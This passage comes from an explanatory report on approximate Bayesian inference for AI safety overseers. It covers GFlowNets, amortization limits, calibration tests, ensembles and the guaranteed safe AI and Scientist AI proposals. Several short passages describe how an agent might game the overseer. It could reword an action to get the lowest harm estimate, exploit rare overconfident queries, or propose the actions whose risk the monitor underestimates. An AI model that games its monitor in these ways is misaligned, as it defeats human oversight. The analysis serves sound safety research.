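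Designers can reduce the risk by making the network explore, since trajectory balance allows training on paths from any source. In large problems, this takes a lot of computation. *Particle GFlowNets* (2026) describes GFlowNets as "often notoriously difficult to train" and says many exploration methods run the network numerous times for each sample. *Partial GFlowNet* (2026) says effective search strategies for such models in large spaces are unexplored, as far as its authors know. Learning Z is another obstacle. According to *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026), training is inefficient while the estimate of Z is inaccurate, and in large problems an accurate estimate is hard to get.

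### What the experiments show

Since 2021, researchers have applied GFlowNets to molecules, evolutionary trees, optimization problems and language models (*Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, 2026). The application closest to an overseer's task is learning which variables cause which. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu and colleagues (2022) trained a network that builds a causal graph one arrow at a time without forming a loop. With five variables there are only 29,281 possible graphs, so they could compute the exact posterior, and the network's probabilities for individual arrows matched it closely. With 20 variables there are about 2 × 10⁷² graphs, too many to compute the exact posterior, so they could compare the samples only with the graph that had generated the data. On that test the method did well against MCMC and other approximations.

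This is good evidence that the method works on small problems, but a match with the true graph does not establish that the network assigns the right probabilities to improbable graphs. Deleu and colleagues also trained a separate network for each dataset, so an overseer using this method would have to train again, or at least continue training, whenever new data arrived.

Hu and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2024). They treated the reasoning between a question and its answer as an unobserved variable and fine-tuned a language model to sample reasoning in proportion to its posterior probability. On a task of classifying sentences as subjective or objective, with ten labelled examples, this raised accuracy by 10.9 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, used a loss derived from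 trajectory balance on models with up to 32 billion parameters and got better results in mathematics than with standard reinforcement learning. Both papers mainly measured whether the models gave better answers, which can happen without an accurate posterior, for instance if a model finds a few good lines of reasoning where it previously found one.

The largest successes of simulation-based training are in predicting missing entries in tables of data. TabPFN is a network that takes a whole table as input and returns predictions, with no further training. Its developers trained it on synthetic tables generated from random causal models, which they drew from a prior. The 2022 version handled about 1,000 rows. The version published in *Nature* in January 2025 was trained on around 130 million synthetic tables and handled 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds, it outperformed an ensemble of the strongest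 earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, raised the limit to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns, and a similar network called TabICL can handle 500,000 rows.

These networks approximate the posterior predictive directly and do it well on tables of real data, so the approach can scale, at least when the questions are similar to one another. But the networks don't produce theories, so an overseer could use one to estimate the average probability of harm but not to find the most cautious theory in a credible set. The number of rows is also a poor measure of how difficult the inference is, because extra rows often make the answer clearer.

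### Why no network can answer every query

Training can take as long as the designers like, so it might find a shortcut that no fast algorithm could find on its own. Complexity theorists study this possibility with the class P/poly. It contains the problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve, with a separate circuit for each input length and no limit on the work needed to find each circuit. A trained network is such a circuit if its size grows only polynomially with the size of the question.

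In 1980 Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published a proof that if P/poly contained all of NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, meaning the classes above that level would contain no additional problems. Most complexity theorists find such a collapse almost as hard to believe as P = NP.

The theorem applies to inference because Dagum and Luby showed that 300 estimates of conditional probabilities, each with an error below 0.5, are enough to solve a formula with 300 variables. If polynomial-size neural networks could produce such estimates for every Bayesian network and every dataset, P/poly would contain NP.

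Fixing the Bayesian network in advance and training for that one alone doesn't help. With 300 variables, there are 35,640,800 possible clauses that join three different variables or their negations, and one large Bayesian network can include a node for each. The data can then specify any particular formula by recording that the nodes for its clauses are true and leaving the other clause nodes unobserved. A trained network that was accurate on all possible data would therefore solve every formula of that size. The number of clause nodes grows only with the cube of the number of variables, so the construction stays polynomial.

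Running the trained network many times does not avoid the result either, because a polynomial number of runs still fits in a circuit of polynomial size. Bengio points out that amortized estimators can be made to converge to the true posteriors as computing power grows, without endless data, so more powerful computers might make the overseer safer. But the convergence has no general rate, and Karp and Lipton's theorem implies that in the worst case the computation almost certainly has to grow faster than any polynomial.

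Amortization offers accuracy only on the query distribution used in training, and even that isn't guaranteed. If there are one-way functions that polynomial-size circuits cannot invert, as cryptographers commonly assume, then for some simulators every polynomial-size network will fail on typical data from its own training distribution.

Training a network also moves the computation into training and may not reduce it. A particular dataset is as rare among the training simulations as it is in rejection sampling, so the network saves computation only if similar datasets have similar posteriors and it can learn about one from the others. This is probably true of pressure readings, but it is not true of an encryption program's outputs, because changing one bit of the hidden key changes the output completely.

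### Errors that remain after training

A network can get the posterior wrong even on data like its training data. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) divides this error into two parts. The approximation gap arises because the network can return only certain shapes of posterior. The amortization gap is the further error from using one set of weights for every dataset instead of fitting the posterior to each dataset separately. In the paper's experiments with models of images, the amortization gap was often the larger of the two.

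The approximation gap can be serious for an overseer that has to keep competing theories. Suppose the data leave a pipe wall equally likely to be about 4 mm or about 10 mm thick. A network that can return only a Gaussian, trained perfectly on the loss above, gives a mean of 7 mm and a standard deviation of 3 mm. Its most probable thickness is therefore 7 mm, which the data have ruled out. More flexible networks can represent both peaks, but they are harder to train.

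The network can fail in a different way when the data are unlike the simulations it was trained on. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), which combines a clinical trial's data with data from outside the trial, warns that its approximation is valid only over the range that the training simulator covers. Outside that range, the loss does not constrain the network's answers. In *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (2022), Cannon, Ward and Schmon tested simulators that were wrong in various ways. They found that these errors can severely reduce accuracy and that none of the remedies they tried worked in every case.

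Exact inference also has trouble when no theory can explain the data, because realizability fails. But if a meter jams at a value that is nearly impossible under every theory, the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule becomes tiny, and the overseer can raise an alarm. A network that maps data straight to probabilities never computes that sum, so it may return a confident answer that looks like any other. Designers can train a separate detector for unusual data or simulate a wider variety of faults, but both depend on someone anticipating roughly how the data might go wrong.

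Networks that answer questions directly can also contradict themselves. Suppose an overseer's network estimates the probability of a burst as 0.01, of a burst with frost as 0.02, and of a burst without frost as 0.02. The last two should add up to the first, so at least one of the three is wrong. The training loss doesn't require these estimates to add up, so they may not unless training has brought each one close to the truth. An agent might then get an action approved by describing it in whichever way gives the lowest estimate.

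*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) reports contradictions of this sort in strong systems. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, and GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time. An overseer can avoid such contradictions by drawing one set of theories and computing all its answers from that set, since averages over the same set are always consistent. The answers can still all be wrong if the set leaves out a theory that matters.

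### Extra computation at run time

The main remedy is to treat the network's answer as an initial approximation and correct it. In importance sampling, the overseer draws theories from the network and weights each one by P(τ) · P(D | τ) / q(τ | D), which corrects for the network drawing some theories too often and others too rarely.

Suppose that, for the water main after a normal month, the network returns 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for theories A, B and C. Then 1,000 draws will include about 900 of A, 90 of B and 10 of C. Each draw of A has a weight of 0.444, each draw of B 1.333 and each draw of C 2, so the weights total about 400, 120 and 20. Dividing each total by their sum, 540, gives the correct posterior of 0.741, 0.222 and 0.037. Ko and Domke offer this step as an option and report that it can improve their network's accuracy.

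The correction fails when the network has nearly ruled out a theory that it should have kept. Suppose the network gives A a probability of 0.77, B 0.23 and C one in a million. A thousand draws will almost certainly not include C, in which case the corrected posterior for C is zero. The weights of A and B are 0.519 and 0.522. Statisticians usually take nearly equal weights as a sign that the network is accurate, so the standard check passes even though C is missing.

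The number of draws needed can also become impractically large. *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) shows that, under fairly general conditions, it is roughly e raised to the power of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the network's distribution. The divergences add up over independent questions. Suppose there are 300 questions and the correct probability for each is 0.5. If the network gives 0.45, the total divergence is about 1.5, and a handful of draws is enough in principle. If it gives 0.29, the total is about 29, and the overseer needs around 4 × 10¹² draws. So run-time sampling is a good way to correct a network's errors only when they are small.

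An overseer can also start Markov chains from the network's draws, or keep training the network on the dataset being analyzed, which can close much of the amortization gap for that dataset. The chains correct errors in the shape of a peak, but they may never reach a peak that the network missed. Both methods sacrifice some of the speed that justified amortization, and they take the most computation on unfamiliar questions, where the overseer most needs them.

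### Would an ensemble do as well?

A simpler way to represent uncertainty is to train several networks from different random starting points and see where they disagree. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, posted it on the AI Alignment Forum on 17 May 2024. A critic argued in the comments that the Bayesian part of Bengio's programme adds little to such an ensemble, and Skalse defended it.

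The critic argued that if the prior is whatever a neural network learns by default, then an ensemble already resembles a sample from the posterior, and its members will share the posterior's flaws. If some other prior is better, developers could adjust ordinary training to favour it. The critic was also less worried about confused models than about models that understand a danger and do not report it, and saw no reason why a posterior would help with those.

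Skalse replied that ordinary networks do not reliably keep track of all the patterns that fit their training data. A network meant to recognize types of tank may learn to tell day from night instead, and it will then be confidently wrong on new pictures. In Skalse's view, an ensemble of five networks does not help much in practice. Skalse conceded that with the default prior a Bayesian learner should behave much like a very large ensemble, but listed four things it might still do better:

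- approximate the posterior with far less computation than the ensemble would need
- come with proofs about how well it learns
- make it easier to condition on very improbable events
- use a prior that people can interpret or change

Skalse called these benefits "a matter of speculation until we have a concrete algorithm to analyse". The critic did not find the first three important. The critic thought the last would be useful, but said that one could build an ensemble of interpretable models without Bayesian methods.

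On ordinary prediction tasks, the evidence supports the critic. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* reports that ensembles typically beat methods labelled Bayesian in both accuracy and calibration (how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies). It adds that this does not count against Bayesian inference, because ensembles often approximate the true posterior predictive more closely than those methods do.

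But safety questions can depend on theories that a small ensemble is unlikely to contain. Even if each member were a perfect draw from the posterior after a normal month, five members would miss theory C 83 per cent of the time, and it would take 80 to include it with 95 per cent probability. For a theory with a posterior probability of 5 × 10⁻⁸, it would take about 60 million members to reach the same 95 per cent.

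Designers can get around this problem if they have an explicit formula for the unnormalized posterior, which makes Skalse's third point the most important of the four for an overseer. They can train a GFlowNet with the posterior times the probability of harm as its reward, so that it favours plausible theories that predict a high risk of harm. For the water main, it would then draw theory C 81 per cent of the time instead of 3.7 per cent. If the theory with a posterior of 5 × 10⁻⁸ predicts certain harm and all the others put the risk at one in a million, the network would draw it about once in 21 draws. But the network has to discover the theory during training. Park and Darwiche proved that this search is intractable in general, and the overseer has to repeat it for each action or train a network that takes the action as an input.

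The critic also asked how an overseer that is cautious about a million models could ever allow anything. Skalse compared the problem to guessing the floor plan of a randomly chosen building. Any particular plan is extremely improbable, but almost all the plausible ones include a door, so one can be nearly certain the building has a door without knowing its plan. This argument works for an overseer that averages over its theories, but not for one that uses the highest harm estimate in its credible set.

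## Carry the approximation error into the harm estimate and test it

Errors in the overseer's posterior carry over into its harm estimate. If the overseer averages over theories, a small error in the posterior causes at most a small error in the average, but if it relies on the most cautious theory in a credible set, an equally small error can make its bound on harm far too low.

### Errors in the average

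Let p be the true posterior over theories and q the overseer's estimate of it. The total variation distance ε between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of theories. The average harm probability under q differs from the average under p by at most ε, because getting from p to q means moving a total probability of ε between theories, and no two theories' harm probabilities differ by more than 1.

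In the earlier example, a network returned 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 for the three theories about the water main, where the correct posterior is 0.741, 0.222 and 0.037. Here ε is 0.159. The estimated average harm is 0.009 instead of 0.027. This error of 0.018 is far smaller than ε, but it puts the estimate below the threshold of 0.01, so the overseer lets the agent raise the pressure.

A designer who knows ε can add it to each harm estimate before comparing the sum with the threshold. Bengio and colleagues propose such a margin for the Predictor in their 2026 paper on Scientist AI, but leave measuring the error to future work. With a threshold of 0.05 and an ε of 0.01, the overseer would allow only actions with estimates below 0.04. With a threshold of one in a million, the same margin would block every action, even one with an estimate of zero.

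The paper also defines "epistemic caution", which concerns cases where the Predictor gives a nearly certain answer that the true posterior doesn't support. For example, the Predictor might put the probability of harm below 0.01 when the posterior puts it above 0.02. If the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in deployment, the share of those queries with such failures shrinks to zero as training continues. Bengio and colleagues note that at any finite stage of training, some rare queries may still get overconfident answers. An agent that looked for those queries could make them common.

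### An error too small to notice

Suppose theory A has a posterior of 0.9999, and the probability of harm under it is 0.01. Theory B has a posterior of 0.0001, the probability of harm under it is 0.9, and B is true. With α set to 0.00005, both theories are in the credible set, so the bound is 0.9.

If a network drops B and gives A a probability of 1, the total variation distance is only 0.0001, and the average harm barely changes, from 0.0101 to 0.01. But the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.01, so an overseer with a threshold of 0.05 approves an action that has a 90 per cent chance of causing harm. An overseer that used the average would have approved it even with exact inference, which is the kind of mistake the credible set is meant to prevent.

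The credible set therefore needs only a limit, c, on the factor by which q understates the true theory's posterior. If α is below δP(i*), the exact posterior stays above α at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, and the estimate then stays above α/c. Because the estimates for all the theories add up to 1, any theory with an estimate above α/c passes the membership test when the designer uses α/c in place of α. Dividing α by c therefore restores the guarantee. In the example, if the network had given B a probability of 0.00001 instead of zero, c would be 10, and lowering α to 0.000005 would bring B back into the set.

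Similar arguments give corrections for the other rules:

| Rule | Error that matters | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average over theories | Total variation distance of up to ε | Add ε to the estimate |
| Largest product of posterior and harm (Proposition 3.3) | True theory understated by a factor of up to c | Multiply the bound by c |
| Weak bound (Proposition 4.3) | The same | Multiply the bound by c |
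| Credible set (Proposition 4.5) | The same | Divide α by c |

These corrections assume that the overseer knows the exact probability of harm under each theory. If its estimates of those probabilities can be too low by up to η, the overseer must also add η to the average, or to the highest estimate in the credible set.

Dividing α by c makes the credible set larger. Whatever the posteriors, the maximum number of theories in the set rises from 1/α to c/α. With δ = 0.05 and a prior of 2⁻²⁰ for the true theory, setting c = 10 raises this maximum from about 21 million to 210 million.

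Nobody knows c, which is the harder problem. It has to hold for the true theory, which the designers cannot identify, and for as long as the overseer is running. If the network gives the true theory a probability of zero, no value of c is large enough. Many networks never output an exact zero, but a network that gave B a probability of one in a billion would still need a c of 100,000.

### Mixing in the prior

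A designer can put a floor under every estimate by mixing in a fixed share λ of the prior:

q(τ) = (1 − λ) · g(τ) + λ · P(τ)

Here g is whatever the network returns. Even if g is random noise, the true theory's estimate is never below λP(i*), so the theory is always in the credible set if α is below λP(i*). With λ = 0.05, the limit on α is the same as for exact inference at 95 per cent confidence, but the true theory stays in the set with certainty.

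The disadvantage is that data can no longer rule out dangerous theories. In the water main example, theory C, the cracked joint, has a prior of 0.2, so its estimate never falls below 0.01. With α = 0.009, it stays in the set and the bound stays at 0.6, however many normal readings follow. With exact inference and the same α, two normal months brought the bound down to 0.02.

If the theories are computer programs and the true one is 8,000 bits long, the set contains every program of up to 8,000 bits, including programs that contradict all the data. The guardrail will therefore refuse nearly everything. Good inference makes this kind of guardrail useful by letting the overseer discard theories that the data contradict.

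For safety, the overseer has to keep the true theory in the set and also find the set's most cautious theory. If it misses the most cautious one, its bound may be too low. A smaller α gives it more theories to search.

### Ranking the true theory among the network's draws

Since c is unknown, designers have to test the estimator. Real data come without a correct posterior to compare with, so designers can use simulated data and compare with the theory that generated them instead.

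Simulation-based calibration uses this fact. The tester draws a theory from the prior, simulates data under it, and takes, say, 99 draws from the network's posterior given those data. The tester picks a test quantity, such as the probability of harm, and ranks the true theory's value among the 99 others, breaking ties at random. Given the data, the true theory is a draw from the exact posterior, so it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks if the network is exact. If the network is overconfident, very high and very low ranks occur too often.

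*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network that ignores the data and returns the prior is guaranteed to pass this test only if the test quantity also ignores the data. Many statisticians had believed that such a network would always pass. The paper recommends adding the likelihood of the simulated data as a test quantity.

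In the water main example, suppose a network ignores the readings and returns a single draw from the prior. When the test quantity is the probability of harm, the true theory outranks this draw half the time, as it would if the draw came from the correct posterior. When the test quantity is the likelihood of the month's readings, the true theory outranks the draw 65 per cent of the time, because it generated the readings and usually fits them better.

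Modrák and colleagues tried this on a small model with two unknowns and three data points. Using the likelihood, they detected a method that returned the prior after a handful of simulations, and one that ignored one of the three data points after about 20 simulations. When the method ignored one data point in a dataset of 20, the likelihood of the whole dataset still showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations. Testing the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the problem relatively quickly, but a tester would have to know which point to check.

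Modrák and colleagues prove that the ratio of the correct posterior to the estimated one is a test quantity that exposes any error in principle, but computing it requires the correct posterior.

Dropped theories are much harder to detect. In the example of theories A and B, B generated one in 10,000 of the simulated datasets that leave it with a posterior of 0.0001. The tester needs about 30,000 of these datasets for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one that B generated. If the test quantity is the probability of harm, a network that drops B raises the frequency of the top rank from 1 per cent to about 1.01 per cent. The tester would need about four million simulations for that excess to reach two standard deviations.

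### Coverage

Coverage tests are simpler. The tester has the network compute a credible interval for an unknown quantity, for example at the 90 per cent level, and counts how often the interval contains the true value over many simulations. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) repeats the count at 20 levels from 0.5 to 99.5 per cent and summarizes the deviations as a calibration error. A network that returns the prior passes this test too, because 90 per cent of theories drawn from the prior fall inside the prior's 90 per cent interval.

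For a guardrail, the natural version of this test is to count how often the credible set contains the true theory. But that count averages over the prior, so it can miss the failure that matters. In the example with A and B, a network that always drops B would still have 99.99 per cent coverage on datasets of that kind. The harm bound's guarantee is stronger than average coverage, because it holds for each theory with a high enough prior, if that theory is true. To test the guarantee for B, the tester has to simulate data specifically from B, and so must already have thought of B.

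*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) describes local tests, which check coverage for particular data rather than on average. Dividing the simulations into groups for these tests leaves fewer in each, and Modrák and colleagues find this approach impractical unless the tester cares about only one group.

If coverage is too low, a designer can widen the regions until they contain the truth often enough. This recalibration is exact only with infinitely many test cases, but conformal prediction gives a guarantee with finitely many. *Prediction Uncertainty Controlled Computer Model Calibration* (2026) applies a version of conformal prediction to an amortized posterior. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a million, conformal prediction needs about a million test cases. The new case must also be exchangeable with the test cases, meaning that their order carries no information, and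 according to the paper, nobody can strictly test this. If an agent chose an action because of the overseer's likely answer, that action is not exchangeable with cases drawn at random.

### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

Another method estimates how far a sampler's output is from the true posterior. On simulated data, a tester can make two estimates of the logarithm of the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule, one that is too low on average and one that is too high. The low estimate comes from a chain that starts from the prior and moves gradually towards the posterior. The high one comes from a chain that starts from an exact draw from the posterior and moves back towards the prior. Such a draw is normally unavailable, but in a simulation the theory that generated the data is one.

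The average gap between the two estimates is an upper bound on the symmetrized Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of the divergences between the sampler's distribution and the posterior in each direction. Modrák and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Grosse and colleagues that estimates this divergence from simulated datasets. The total variation distance is at most half the square root of the divergence, so a divergence of 0.01 means that ε is at most 0.05. That is useful for an averaging guardrail with a threshold of 0.1. Showing that ε is below one in a million with this bound would require a divergence below 4 × 10⁻¹².

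This test can find a missing theory when that theory generated the data, because the backward chain then starts from it. In most simulations neither chain visits a very improbable theory, so the two estimates can agree while both are slightly too low. The method is designed for chains and similar samplers, so it is easier to apply to the corrections an overseer makes at run time than to the network itself.

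### Splitting a rare event into steps

Rare harms cause a similar difficulty within a single theory, but this difficulty has a partial remedy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies how likely a language model is to produce a particular harmful output, at probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where simple sampling would take too much computation. Its method splits the event into levels, each fairly likely once a run has reached the previous one.

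For example, a risk of one in a million might be split into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. In the ideal case, 10,000 simulations per step give a typical relative error of about 7 per cent. Direct simulation would need about 185 million runs for the same accuracy. The method requires a score for how close each run came to the event, such as the pressure in the main. It helps compute harm under a known theory but does not find theories the overseer has missed.

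### Coherence across questions

Some tests can be run without knowing the correct answers, because they check for contradictions between a network's answers to related questions. One uses the law of total probability: the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible case, weighted by how likely each case is.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested this on seven language models. In one question, several sources of varying reliability report on whether a textile plant will close. One newspaper is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Each model gave the component probabilities and the overall probability in separate conversations.

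GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most consistent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Their gaps varied from question to question, so no fixed correction would remove them. Within each model, answers with large gaps were on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth, in log-odds, as consistent ones. An overseer could therefore treat a large gap as a warning, but whether the direct or the combined answer was closer to the truth depended on the model.

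Even a model trained to give calibrated probabilities can be inconsistent. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, which the company TypeSafe built for automated decisions. They asked it whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. When exactly one of three labels applied, Jev's probabilities for the three added up to 1.14 on average. An ordinary language model, Qwen3.8-27B, did worse. When they read its probabilities from the first word of its answer, it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

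But these tests cannot detect a dropped theory, because the probabilities from the network that gives A a probability of 1 are always consistent with each other. Potash also used only questions whose probabilities lay between 0.1 and 0.9, because answers near 0 or 1 would be trivially consistent. The gaps therefore don't measure how consistent the models are about rare harms.

### How well calibrated are learned posteriors?

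Recent networks do well on these tests when the data are like their training data. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) trained a network to infer 16 properties of pairs of stars that pass in front of each other. In 4,999 new simulations, the ranks were approximately uniform for all 16 properties. *Modeling multi-agent motion dynamics in immersive rooms* (2025) found good coverage for one group of unknowns and slight overconfidence for another.

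Performance is worse on unfamiliar data. Ko and Domke tested the network described earlier, which accepts different statistical models as input. On problems within its training range, its 90 per cent intervals contained the true value 87.5 per cent of the time. On two sets of larger problems outside that range, they did so only 57 and 74 per cent of the time. Importance sampling with 4,096 draws barely changed the coverage within the training range.

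Errors in the simulator can have the same effect. *A Calibration Audit of a Gaia XP White-Dwarf Main-Sequence Binary Catalog* (2026) trained a network on simulated starlight and then distorted part of the spectrum. Without the distortion, coverage was almost exactly right. As the distortion grew, coverage fell, and the network became overconfident about how much of the light came from the companion star.

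Recalibration helps only partly. In *Strong Lensing Cosmology with Population-level Calibrated Neural Ratio Estimation* (2026), recalibration reduced a network's overconfidence but did not eliminate it. *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) tested recalibration with very few extreme cases. With the fewest, calibration could improve while predictions of the most extreme outcomes got worse.

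These results are encouraging for averages and ordinary intervals. But a network with excellent 90 per cent intervals can still underestimate a theory's posterior probability by a factor of a thousand when the true value is one in a million.

### How well calibrated are language models?

Language models now forecast some questions well. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) gave AI agents access to information published before 1 July 2026 and tested them on later events. On 54 questions linked to a prediction market, the best agents matched the market's accuracy. Across all 287 questions, however, the agents did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5 about a quarter of the time, on average.

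The Brier score, the usual measure of accuracy in such tests, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. It barely penalizes underestimating a rare risk. Forecasting zero when the true risk is one in a million worsens the expected score by only 10⁻¹².

Simulated worlds allow a better test, because researchers can replay them to measure the true probabilities. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used a version of the city-building game SimCity and replayed each situation 1,000 times. They asked 24 models 940 questions about events with true probabilities of at most 5 per cent. The true probabilities averaged 1.5 per cent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent, with more capable models overestimating less.

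In an overseer, overestimates would mostly cause unnecessary refusals. But the test makes overestimation look more common than it is. Lee and colleagues chose the questions for their low true probabilities, so even random errors would tend to be too high. They also ran most models at their lowest reasoning setting and found that the size of the bias depended on how they asked. And 1,000 replays cannot distinguish a risk of one in a million from zero.

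Models can also underestimate how extreme an outcome will be. In a strategy game, Lee and colleagues asked models for a value that the outcome had only a 25 per cent chance of exceeding. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded these values 55.8 per cent of the time on average. The same error appeared in forecasts of historical measles cases in the United States. An overseer with this bias would underestimate harms that depend on something, such as an outbreak, growing past a limit. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), by contrast, more capable models raised their upper estimates, which helped when growth continued but made forecasts worse in the more common cases where it did not. According to the paper, scoring forecasts at a single threshold can miss such errors.

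Language models do better when they have closely related results to work from. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) asked models to estimate how often an AI agent succeeds on cybersecurity tests, given a description of the agent and the success rates of other agents. Average calibration errors ranged from 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points.

They can do much worse without such results, as Khaitan and Ortega (2026) found with open problems in geometry in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked 100 problems and estimated that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving each one. Its estimates averaged 61.7 per cent, but it resolved only 10.3 per cent. It did tend to give higher probabilities to the problems it resolved.

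Part of this overconfidence may come from the selection. A model that picks the problems with the highest estimates will tend to pick those it has overestimated. Similarly, an agent that proposes the actions with the lowest harm estimates will tend to propose those whose harm the overseer has underestimated. Suppose ten actions each carry a risk of 0.01, and the overseer's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. In 99.9 per cent of cases, at least one estimate will be 0.001, and the agent can propose that action.

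## Judge the published proposals against these results

Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI both need a posterior over theories, and their proponents accept that nobody can compute it exactly in general. For guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues expect approximations to improve with computing power, and they rank verifiers by how much each can prove. For Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues claim accuracy only in the limit, and they argue separately that a Predictor can be safe before it reaches that limit.

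### What guaranteed safe AI expects of approximation

Dalrymple and colleagues concede that exact Bayesian induction is typically intractable, but they name two methods that might make an approximate version tractable: GFlowNets, and sequential Monte Carlo applied to theories written as probabilistic programs. The methods can also be combined, because a GFlowNet can steer the Monte Carlo particles towards promising theories, and the particles can serve as training data for the GFlowNet.

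Both methods improve with more computation, which is the main reason their proponents are confident in them. Sequential Monte Carlo provably converges as the number of particles grows, and the proponents expect a larger or longer-trained network to converge too. Developers could keep training the network while the overseer is in use, or estimate its error by sampling.

For the network, this expectation is weaker than a theorem. A GFlowNet can reach zero loss on every path it visits and still miss a quarter of the posterior, as in the earlier pipe-fault example. Sampling measures the error only among theories the sampler reaches. A more useful check, also in their paper, is to see how much credence the network gives to theories that scientists have already proposed. This would expose a network that had dropped the cracked joint, but only if someone had already proposed that theory.

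Some applications need very little probabilistic inference. For an AI system that translates programs from C to Rust, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do, so there is no posterior to compute. But a medical adviser needs a model of the human body, and a system that designs climate interventions needs a model of how the climate responds. In the most ambitious version proposed by Dalrymple and colleagues, the world model would be a verified abstraction of the laws of physics. Even that model would require inference. As they point out, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply, so someone has to infer them from data.

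### The verifier levels

Dalrymple and colleagues sort verifiers into eleven levels:

| Level | What the verifier does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, which may be ad hoc (1), standardized (2) or generated at random from templates (3) |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for inputs that cause failures, using only the system's responses (4) or its internal states as well (5) |
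| 6 | Uses probabilistic inference that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines level 6 with a search guided by internal states |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Gives a number that the true probability of failure cannot exceed, relative to the world model |
| 10 | Adds a proof short enough for people to read and check |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires level 8, 9 or 10 for strong guarantees, but its definition of guaranteed safe AI also accepts an asymptotic guarantee, so a system can qualify at level 6. Sequential Monte Carlo is at level 6 when it has no error bound for a finite number of particles. A GFlowNet reaches level 6 only if its training converges.

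Some methods from earlier sections do better. Supermartingale certificates and exact inference on low-treewidth networks belong at level 9. The method that adds up the probabilities of the cases it has examined and assumes the worst about the rest fits level 8 or 9, because it shows how much it has left out. Each method works only on suitable models or gives bounds that may be too loose to use.

Better theorem provers would help. Dalrymple and colleagues proposed training an AI prover on the mathematical literature and letting it interact only with a proof checker, so that it never acts in the outside world. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, but some correct harm bounds probably have no short proof to find.

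A level 9 verifier will probably have to reject some safe actions, however good its prover. Suppose the variables of a Boolean formula are set by independent fair coin flips, and harm follows if one more fair coin lands heads. Suppose also that the data show that either this last coin landed heads and the formula holds, or it landed tails and every variable is true. If the formula has s solutions, the probability of harm given the data is s/(s + 1). This is zero when there are no solutions and at least 1/2 otherwise, so a proof that the risk is below 1/2 also proves that the formula has no solution. If every formula without a solution had such a proof, of polynomial length and checkable in polynomial time, then NP would equal coNP, the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a quick check, which most complexity theorists doubt.

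A high verifier level does not correct errors in the world model either. In the earlier water main example, if a network assigns too low a probability to the cracked joint, a verifier could correctly prove that the average risk under the network's probabilities is below 0.01, even though the risk under the true posterior is 0.027.

Dalrymple and colleagues would limit the damage by monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and by approving it for only a short period at a time. Shorter periods help a lot if the errors are spread over time. In the earlier example, with an error probability of 0.001 per step, their bound rises from 0.37 for 1,000 steps to 0.99 for ten. But the monitor has to detect the problem before it causes harm, which is difficult if a cracked joint shows no sign until the main bursts.

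### What the Scientist AI Predictor learns

The 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* divides Scientist AI into a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero released in July 2026, uses one network, the Predictor, for most of this work.

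The Predictor's training data must distinguish facts from claims. For example, the data might record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The claim itself is a latent statement, meaning that the data don't record whether it is true, so the Predictor has to estimate its probability. Bengio and colleagues hope this will teach the Predictor to explain what people say instead of imitating it.

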